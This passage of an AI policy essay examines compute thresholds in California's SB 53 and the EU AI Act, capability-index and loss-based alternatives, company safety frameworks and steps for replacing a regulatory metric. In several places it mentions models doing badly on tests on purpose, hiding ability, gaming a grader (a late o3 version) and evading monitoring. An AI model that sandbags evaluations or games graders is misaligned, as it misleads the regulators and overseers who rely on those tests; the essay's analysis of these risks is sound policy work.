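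Compute is also harder for outsiders to check than the formula suggests. Nesov first guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. After reading Kaplan's post, he guessed 450 billion parameters in use at a time and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 27 trillion tokens and about 7.3 × 10^25 operations, below California's threshold. He had also assumed that Anthropic used a less precise number format, in which chips typically work twice as fast. SB 53 counts every operation equally, so using that format could double the legal total for the same chips running for the same time.

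Better algorithms are the main reason that less computing now goes further. Ho and colleagues, whose method for linking benchmark scores appeared earlier, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, the computing needed to match a model that originally took 10^26 operations falls to:

10^26 ÷ 6 = 1.7 × 10^25 after one year

10^26 ÷ 36 = 2.8 × 10^24 after two years

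It would drop below the European threshold after about 15 months. Assuming a constant rate probably exaggerates the fall, because some improvements work well only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that makes a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A small developer could not assume it would get the same benefit as a large one.

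Even so, a developer with more efficient methods can train a more capable model with less computation. Suppose one company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations using older methods, while another uses 5 × 10^25 operations and methods six times as efficient. The second model is equivalent to one trained with 3 × 10^26 operations using the older methods, so it is probably more capable than the first, but only the first company falls under SB 53. Level of service led to a similar mistake when the infill apartments failed the test and the ones at the edge of town passed.

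Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between computing and capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first stage of training. On Anthropic's index of general capability, they scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored lower on the index, 137 to 149. The companies measure prediction on different data, and the index scores come from tests with different settings, so small gaps mean little. SB 53 and the EU's Act both count the computing used for reinforcement learning after pretraining. Neither counts the computing a model uses to work through a problem after its release, which can also improve its answers.

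### Should the number go up or down?

Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) raises the opposite concern to Kaplan's. As chips improve and companies invest more, more models could cross 10^26, and SB 53 could apply to developers it was never meant to cover. Both problems can occur at once, since less efficient companies may cross the threshold while more efficient ones produce better models below it.

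Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. Legislators who want to regulate only the most advanced developers should raise it when many others catch up. If they want to regulate any model that could help someone kill a large number of people, they should lower it as such models take less computing to train, because these models remain dangerous even when other companies have better ones.

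SB 53 leans toward the first aim. Its yearly review is meant to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". But the bill's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The department can therefore carry out its review as instructed and still recommend a definition that leaves out dangerous models.

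The main argument against a lower threshold is the cost to small companies. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed cutoff of 10^25 operations because large companies could afford compliance more easily than small ones. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, leading models take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed cutoff. Four days later, Kaplan's post suggested that the gap was much smaller, at least for Anthropic. Sacks's point about costs still holds, though a law can address it by requiring less of small companies, as California's does.

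### What could replace compute?

The most direct alternative is to measure what a model can do. A law might apply to any model that scores above a set value on an index combining many benchmarks. A threshold of 138 on Anthropic's index would have covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 but not GPT-4.5. According to hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, this index is Anthropic's private version of one that Epoch AI publishes, and its scores are not comparable with the public ones because it relies mostly on Anthropic's own tests. A regulator would need its own version, and would have to replace the tests as they stopped being useful.

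A legal trigger would also give companies a reason to score low, reversing the usual incentive. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could test its model with too little time or without useful tools, or train it to do badly on the tests. The model might also do badly on purpose if it recognized the tests. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, warned that capability-based rules rely on accurate evaluations and that evaluations were not on track for that role. A capability test also comes late because it requires an existing model, whereas California's review favors definitions that developers can apply before training.

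Pretraining loss would give an answer somewhat earlier. It measures how badly a model predicts text:

Loss = −(average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a loss of 1.39, and one that gives it one in two has a loss of 0.69. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree not to go below certain losses until they can understand and monitor their models better. He meant this as a voluntary limit, but a law could use the same number.

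Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, conclude that such a limit would be good, but not as good as other proposals. They object partly that developers could game it. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be higher because it would be bad at predicting ordinary text that contains the letter. A regulator could ban that trick, but not every similar one. Loss also doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that limiting pretraining alone could push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may make their models harder to keep safe.

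Revenue is much easier to check, because companies already keep accounts. A revenue test also spares start-ups. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 for this reason. They later raised it to $500 million. Counting affiliates' revenue makes it harder for a company to avoid the test by splitting in two. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the two thresholds together give the law a clear scope, but that the definition of a frontier model could be better.

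A revenue test can miss a lab that raises billions of dollars from investors and trains a dangerous model before it sells anything. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue passed $500 million in January would not count as large until the following January. A test based on research spending would cover such a lab sooner. A test based on the cost of a single training run would have the same weakness as one based on compute, since better algorithms reduce both cost and compute. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which would have left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

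The EU's AI Act also lets the Commission designate individual models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations if their capabilities or reach are equivalent to those of larger ones. The Commission can act by itself or after a warning from a panel of scientists. An annex lists what it should consider, including test results, the amount of training data, and the number of users. A company can't escape designation just by staying below the threshold, but it can withhold information, lobby the Commission, or challenge the decision in court. Small developers can't be sure in advance what the Commission will decide, and defenders of level of service had the same worry about deciding case by case.

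These weaknesses are a reason to use compute as an early screen and to give someone the power to add models it misses. Kaplan proposes testing finished models' capabilities and their ability to evade monitoring, measuring how much of the work of building new models is done by AI, and placing independent evaluators inside the companies. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that California set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. If the legislature agreed, the level of the compute threshold would matter less, because companies below it would also have some duties.

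### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Large AI companies also have safety frameworks that describe in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous without stronger protections. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, gives the example of a model that can help people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. To test for this ability, a company can ask novices to simulate the key steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare their success rates. These thresholds are more directly related to the danger than a count of operations is. But the company chooses the threshold, usually runs the test, and can change either.

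Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if a model's capabilities got ahead of its protections. Version 3, in February 2026, largely dropped that promise as a unilateral commitment and replaced it with published safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that stopping alone would achieve little if less careful competitors kept going. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* magazine that without clear thresholds, danger might grow gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

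Anthropic's reasons are plausible, and its point about unclear tests would also apply to a capability threshold in law. But a promise to stop is most useful when a company would lose a lot by stopping. If the company can withdraw the promise once it sees how much it would lose, outsiders can't rely on it as they would on a statute.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It kept two risk levels, High and Critical, and dropped the lower ones, including the "Medium" level for autonomy that it had tied to SWE-bench Verified. It also stopped treating persuasion as a category of catastrophic risk and chose to handle it through its rules for users. OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections. It would first check that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would announce the change.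 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the company for no longer promising to test specially trained versions of most models. Extra training can bring out abilities that an ordinary test misses.

SB 53 gives these private documents some legal force. A large frontier developer must publish its framework, follow it, and publicly explain any material change within 30 days. The attorney general can seek penalties if the company breaks its own rules. However, as the Assembly committee noted, the law does not prescribe how strict those rules must be. A company that promises more therefore takes on more legal risk, which gives it a reason to promise less. The public explanations should at least let the state see this happening.

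It is harder to see whether a company has judged its own thresholds correctly. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to keep the information from other developers. METR disclosed that there were redactions, and much of the evidence could be interpreted in more than one way anyway. A regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality might be able to see and check more than the public can.

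### Standards under the EU's Act

A threshold in the AI Act determines which models have to meet the Act's requirements. The Act leaves much of how developers can show that they meet them to harmonized standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. A company can choose not to follow the standard, but then it has to prove compliance in some other way.

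Standards take years to write. In May 2023 the Commission asked two bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, by April 2025. They missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for these systems, partly because companies did not have the standards they needed to comply.

That request did not cover the largest general-purpose models. Until a suitable standard exists, their developers can follow a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Under the code, companies set and justify their own levels of acceptable risk, so it also relies on frameworks they write.

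The Commission could lower the 10^25 threshold within months, but many more developers might then need to follow a code written with a few large companies in mind. If the Commission replaced compute with a capability test, auditors and engineers would also need an agreed way to run it. The longer they build their methods around the current rules, the harder those rules will be to change, even if the Commission still needs only a delegated act to change the threshold.

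## Where does the comparison between roads and AI fail, and what survives?

Traffic engineers graded American roads by level of service for half a century, but a threshold for AI models can go out of date within a year or two. AI companies also know far more about their models than regulators do, and a model, unlike a road, may behave differently when someone tests it. AI regulators therefore have to work faster and check more, but the steps for replacing a metric stay much the same.

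### Road metrics as AI objectives

The closest published link between the two fields concerns self-driving cars. In his Berkeley doctoral dissertation, *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, Gilbert (2021) asked what a company should tell a fleet of these cars to optimize. An objective that covers only the speed and safety of the fleet's own trips leaves out its effects on everyone else, so Gilbert collected measures of those effects that could be added. His list includes both level of service and vehicle miles traveled, along with less familiar measures such as how many market stalls a pedestrian can visit when cars keep getting in the way.

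One of his formulas covers induced travel. A person takes a ride if:

Value of the ride ≥ hours of travel × value of an hour + fare

The fleet's carbon dioxide emissions then equal the total length of the rides people take times emissions per mile. Suppose a ten-mile, half-hour ride has a $4 fare and is worth $12 to someone. If she values her time at $20 an hour, the ride costs her $14 in total, so she stays home. If she can work in the car, so that an hour of travel costs her only $10, the total falls to $9 and she goes. Her trip adds ten miles of driving, which an objective based only on delay would not count.

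Gilbert argues that a crude measure of a side effect is better than none. He leaves it to transportation experts to reconsider older standards and draws no lesson from California's switch. His dissertation shows how a road metric could become an AI objective, but governments that want to replace a metric will learn more from the cases in earlier sections.

### How AI differs

Nearly seven years passed between SB 743 and California's statewide deadline. An AI rule that took as long would arrive several generations of models too late. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of general capability began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores 154 on that index. A year later, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a LessWrong post by ptd (2026), gave GPT-6 Astra's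 score as 169. Five points used to correspond to a doubling in the length of tasks models can complete, as measured by METR. If that still held, the 15-point difference would mean tasks about eight times as long.

AI's fast pace makes benchmarks easier to revise, because few contracts and habits build up around a test that lasts a year. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing it. Laws and auditors' methods change more slowly, so the same pace makes legal thresholds harder to keep up to date.

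A good replacement metric is harder to choose for AI because knowledge is concentrated in the companies. Any engineer with traffic counts can check a delay study, but checking an AI company's claims requires access to its models and records. Even with access at Anthropic, METR could publish little of the evidence it found most useful. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as letting companies design their own safety practices, because they hold much of the expertise, while government bodies verify the results.

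Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers outsiders somewhat more. The company reports how much of its research AI does, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk staff. This would help, although Anthropic picked the measures itself. Once someone has chosen a new metric, however, the switch is easier in AI than it was for roads, because only a few companies would have to change their methods, compared with 539 cities and counties in California.

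Roads don't react to measurement, but the people who build and use them do, and European carmakers gamed their emissions tests. An AI system can game a test itself, as when a late version of o3 kept its promises because it had learned that its grader rewarded honesty. This makes revision harder, because good results on a new metric may not hold outside the test. Gilbert and colleagues recommend recording behavior that the reward leaves out. They also suggest removing parts of the reward one at a time to see whether the system is exploiting any of them.

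Revising a metric is easier for AI than for roads because most models have a short working life. A road widened to protect a grade of D will still be there decades after the city stops using the grade, but a new AI rule soon applies to most of the models in use. The exceptions are models whose weights a developer has published, because a regulator that wrongly allows their release can't recall the copies.

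### Six steps for replacing a metric

The steps below come from a few cases where the replacement went ahead. They are sensible, but nobody has shown that they cause a replacement to succeed.

1. List every rule, contract and tool that uses the old metric. California took driver delay out of environmental review but left it in city plans and fees, and McCahill thinks the grade is so ingrained that probably no single measure could replace it. A list for 10^26 operations would start with the California, New York and Illinois laws that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. It would also include proposed international agreements, many of which rely on checking compute, as backslashN points out.
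2. Write the goal into law and leave the metric to rules, as SB 743 did by naming lower emissions as an aim and letting a state office choose the measure. SB 53 puts the number itself in the statute.
3. Name a successor before removing the old metric, as American regulators did by backing SOFR years before LIBOR ended.
4. Run both metrics for a fixed period, as the European Union did with its car tests. Base any conversion on results that companies can't choose, because carmakers declared inflated figures during the overlap.
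5. Translate old commitments, as Congress did by adding a fixed spread to LIBOR contracts. Where no formula exists, set a date for renegotiating them.
6. Set a date for ending the old metric's use. LIBOR had one. California set none for removing delay from city plans, and it is still in most of them.

### An illustration: replacing the 10^26 trigger

The index, threshold and models in this example are invented. Suppose California wants a transparency report on any new model capable enough to help someone cause a catastrophe, regardless of how much compute its developer used to train it. The state replaces SB 53's threshold of 10^26 training operations with a score of 155 on its own index, which combines many tests, as Epoch AI's index does.

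Others have already proposed rules based on capability. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as controlling when developers build AIs above a specified capability level, though they call their proposals tentative. Pretraining loss would be a poor substitute for a capability index in such rules, because GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

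| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2027 | The legislature passes a bill that states the goal, keeps 10^26 in force for now and lets the Department of Technology set the index and the score |
| January to June 2028 | The department chooses the tests, scores models already on sale and lists the rules and contracts that use 10^26 |
| July to December 2028 | Companies report both measures, and either one triggers the duties |
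| January 1, 2029 | The 10^26 trigger ends |
| Every six months afterwards | The department replaces outdated tests and reviews the score |

Companies would still have to count operations, because no one can score a model before it is trained. Anyone planning a training run above 10^25 operations would notify the department and let it test the finished model before release. Most of these developers would have no further obligations. This partly answers David Sacks's complaint, reported by EconoTimes, that a 10^25 cutoff would subject less capable models to rules meant for advanced ones. The department could also order tests of smaller models that seemed unusually capable.

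| Invented model | Training operations | Score (likely range) | Old trigger | New trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10^26 | 168 (165–171) | Covered | Covered |
| B | 6 × 10^25 | 162 (159–165) | Not covered | Covered |
| C | 2 × 10^26 | 146 (143–149) | Covered | Dropped if a second test agrees |
| D | 8 × 10^25 | 154 (151–158) | Not covered | Covered unless a second test clears it |

Model B is the reason for the change. Some real models may resemble it, such as the Claude Opus 4 models that Vladimir Nesov guessed were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The new rule would cover any of them that scored at least 155 on the state's index.

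Model C took more computing to train than Model B but scores lower. Its developer may have trained it inefficiently, or the model may be hiding some of its ability. Outside testers would train it further to see what else it could do, and the department would stop covering it only if it still scored below 155. During the six months when both triggers applied, it would stay covered whatever its score.

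The index is not precise enough to place Model D above or below 155. Epoch AI's score for Gemini 3 Pro has the same problem, since its range runs from 151.5 to 158.4. The department would treat such a model as covered until further tests put the whole range below 155. This errs on the side of caution and gives the company a reason to cooperate with the testers.

The department would also have to choose the tests itself. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method can estimate a model's score from any subset of the tests, so a company that wanted a low score could leave out the tests on which its model did best. When the department replaced some of the tests, it would score the same group of models on the old and new versions and adjust the threshold to match. It should use models released before anyone knew about the change, so that companies could not lower the new threshold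 by doing badly on purpose.

Companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that its risk stays below some limit. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that this is hard to do when the model passes every test. The problem matters less for a threshold of 155, because a model that passes every test is clearly above it. But the same tests could not support stricter duties at much higher scores, such as ptd's proposal that companies devote 25 percent of their computing to safety by the time models reach 205.

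Contracts that refer to frontier models under SB 53 would switch to the new definition unless the parties had agreed otherwise. Congress did something similar for LIBOR contracts that had no workable fallback.

Even this timetable may be too slow. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, but if the best score kept rising by 15 points a year, it would be about 200 when the 10^26 trigger ended. By then, a threshold of 155 might cover dozens of ordinary products. That would fit the bill's goal only if all of them could still help someone cause a catastrophe. The index also measures general ability, which is only a proxy for danger.

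### The case against easy revision

A company planning a training run needs to know which rules will apply when it finishes. If the department changed the score every six months, the company could face new duties halfway through training. The department could avoid this by keeping the same score for any run already registered, though some capable models would then be exempt under an older rule.

Frequent changes also make it harder to tell whether a policy is working. California could limit this problem by continuing to publish operation counts after they stop triggering any duties, as San Francisco still publishes its old street grades.

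A more serious objection is that if an agency can easily tighten a rule, it can also easily loosen it. A government could raise the threshold shortly before a favored company reached it. Anthropic could drop its promise to pause just as easily, because it had set the rule itself.

Frequent revision also gives companies more chances to influence the rules, and the largest can afford to send experts to every hearing. Gilbert and colleagues describe a less obvious kind of capture, in which public agencies change their work to suit a company's system. A self-driving fleet that doesn't respond to pedestrians' gestures works better if pedestrians keep out of its way, so a city might restrict where they can walk. Similarly, an AI regulator that relied on the measures Anthropic publishes could come to neglect risks those measures don't cover.

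These objections support making the goal hard to change. They are a weaker argument for keeping the number fixed, because even if the number stays the same, the law will cover different models as training methods improve.

Adaptive regulation is meant to combine some of the benefits of stability and change. Lawmakers decide in advance when to review a rule, who will collect the evidence and what findings would justify a revision. According to GovAI, acting too early on AI policy can entrench ineffective rules, while waiting can leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Jakub Pachocki's proposed limits on loss would work similarly, with each tied to a particular milestone, according to Kaplan. Stating the condition beforehand makes it easier to notice when someone moves the limit for another reason.

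A scheduled review can still come late. The U.S. Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its national air quality standards every five years, yet the agency set an ozone standard in 1997 and did not tighten it until 2008. California could guard against such delays by including a default in the bill in the illustration, as Congress did for LIBOR contracts. The bill could name an existing public index and a score on it that would take effect if the department had not chosen its own index and score by July 2028.
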